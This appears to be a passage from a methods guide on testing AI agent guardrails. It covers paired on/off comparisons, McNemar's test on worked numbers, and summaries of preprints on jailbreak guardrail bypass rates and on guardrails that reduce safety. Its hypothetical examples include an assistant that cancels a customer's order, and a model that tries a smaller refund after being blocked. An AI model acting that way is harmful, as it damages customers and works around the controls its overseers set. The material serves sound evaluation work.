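A deletion test shows whether an evaluation detects a missing control. To measure how much the control changes the outcome, the auditor can use a paired comparison, running each case once with the control on and once with it off. Everything else should stay the same, and ideally whoever judges the outcomes should not know which setting produced them.

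Suppose the shop runs 200 cases this way and gets the following results.

| | Harmless with control on | Harmful with control on |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless with control off** | 178 | 2 |
| **Harmful with control off** | 12 | 8 |

Twenty cases are harmful with the control off and ten with it on, so the harm rate falls from 10% to 5%.

McNemar's test, a standard statistical test for paired yes-or-no results, can show whether chance could easily explain the difference. It uses only the 14 pairs with different outcomes. If the control made no difference to the overall harm rate, each of those pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2, in either direction, is:

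*p* = 2 × (1 + 14 + 91) / 2¹⁴ = 212 / 16,384 ≈ 0.013

The numbers in brackets are the ways to get zero, one or two heads in 14 tosses. A result this uneven would be unusual if the control had no effect. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 1.4 to 8.6 percentage points, so the true reduction could be much smaller or larger than 5 points.

Pairing makes the comparison more sensitive because each case is compared with itself. If the auditor treated the results as two unrelated groups of 200, a common test would give a *p*-value of about 0.06.

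The auditor should report the 12 cases that were harmful only with the control off and the 2 that were harmful only with it on, not just the net reduction. If those counts were 60 and 50, the net reduction would still be 5 points, but the *p*-value would be about 0.39. A control that caused harm in 50 cases would also need urgent attention, even if it reduced harm on average.

Even two such cases are worth reading. For example, the assistant might cancel a customer's order and then try to refund it. If the check blocks the refund, the customer has neither the product nor the money. The comparison should also include ordinary requests, to catch a control that blocks too much.

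### When the model's answers vary

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same case can end differently under identical settings. Suppose each of the 200 cases has a 10% chance of a harmful outcome on any run, with or without the control. Two runs of a case would then disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), so the comparison would produce about 36 differing pairs even though the control had no effect.

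McNemar's test allows for this in the overall difference, because random disagreements are equally likely to go in either direction. But one pair of runs can't show that the control caused the result in a particular case. For each of the two cases that were harmful only with the control on, the auditor could do 20 more runs with the control off and 20 with it on. If a case is harmful in 2 runs with the control off and 3 with it on, the original difference was probably chance. If it is harmful in none of the runs with the control off and 18 with it on, the control is probably causing the harm.

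Repeated runs don't count as new cases. If an auditor runs 200 cases ten times with the control on and ten times with it off, the 2,000 pairs of runs still represent only 200 situations. The auditor should calculate each case's harm rate under each setting, then analyse the 200 differences.

Conventional software can also behave differently from one run to the next. Winter and colleagues (2023) warn that this can produce misleading results when testers compare a run with a fault-free reference run. To avoid this problem, Rahman and colleagues ran the tests twice and kept only those that passed both times and made the same decisions in the same order. Applying that rule to an AI pipeline could eliminate most of the cases.

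An auditor could record the tool calls a model proposes and send the same calls through the pipeline twice, once with the control on and once with it off. This removes the model's randomness from the comparison, but it can't show how the model would respond to being blocked. The model might, for example, try a smaller refund.

### When there is no difference

If none of the 200 cases is harmful with the control off, finding no harm with it on is another vacuous pass.

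A few harmful cases may not be enough either. McNemar's exact test can give a *p*-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, only if at least six pairs differ, even when all of them favour the control. If a control prevented harm in all five cases that needed it, and no other pairs differed, the *p*-value would be 2 × 0.5⁵, or 0.0625.

The auditor should report how many cases were harmful without the control and how often the control intervened. Counts of attempted violations, like those in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, are also useful because they show whether the controls had anything to stop.

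Adding cases known to need the control makes an effect easier to detect, but its size then depends on the mix of cases. A 5-point reduction in a test made up mostly of harmful requests could be far smaller among the shop's ordinary customers.

### Published guardrail comparisons

The most informative evaluation would report how often a guardrail ran on the cases that required it, and the outcomes with and without it. A limited search for guardrail evaluations from 2025 and 2026 found none that clearly reported both, but several preprints report part of this.

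*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) covers agents that act in physical environments. Its "bypass rate" is the share of unsafe episodes in which the guardrail never intervenes, and its "hazard success rate" is the share in which harm follows. The hazard success rate is usually lower because the agent may fail to carry out a harmful instruction. The bypass rate differs from a skip rate because it counts both episodes in which the guardrail never ran and episodes in which it ran and wrongly allowed the instruction.

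*RAIL Guard* (2026) uses a design closer to the paired comparison. It runs scenarios on four models under four conditions, with 1,600 runs in each. One condition has no guardrail, one evaluates only text before allowing a tool call, one evaluates the tool call itself, and one also tries to repair the agent's plan. With a counter at the guardrail's entry, the experiment could link differences in outcomes to whether the guardrail ran.

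The results in *AgentGuard* (2026) illustrate why an evaluation should count both the runs a control improves and the runs it makes worse. Three reviewers judged the guardrail's effect on 300 runs of a coding agent. They found that it improved safety in 129 runs and had an adverse effect in 32, including seven in which it reduced safety. In 55 runs, the agent did less of the legitimate work. According to the preprint, the main remaining challenge is continuing safely after the guardrail intervenes.

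Records from live use can't replace these comparisons. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a preprint, describes a system that logs the guardrail's decision and the final outcome for every interaction, but cautions that the rates of allowed and blocked requests are not error rates, which require examples with known answers or independent review. A 5% block rate, for example, doesn't show whether the guardrail blocked the right requests.
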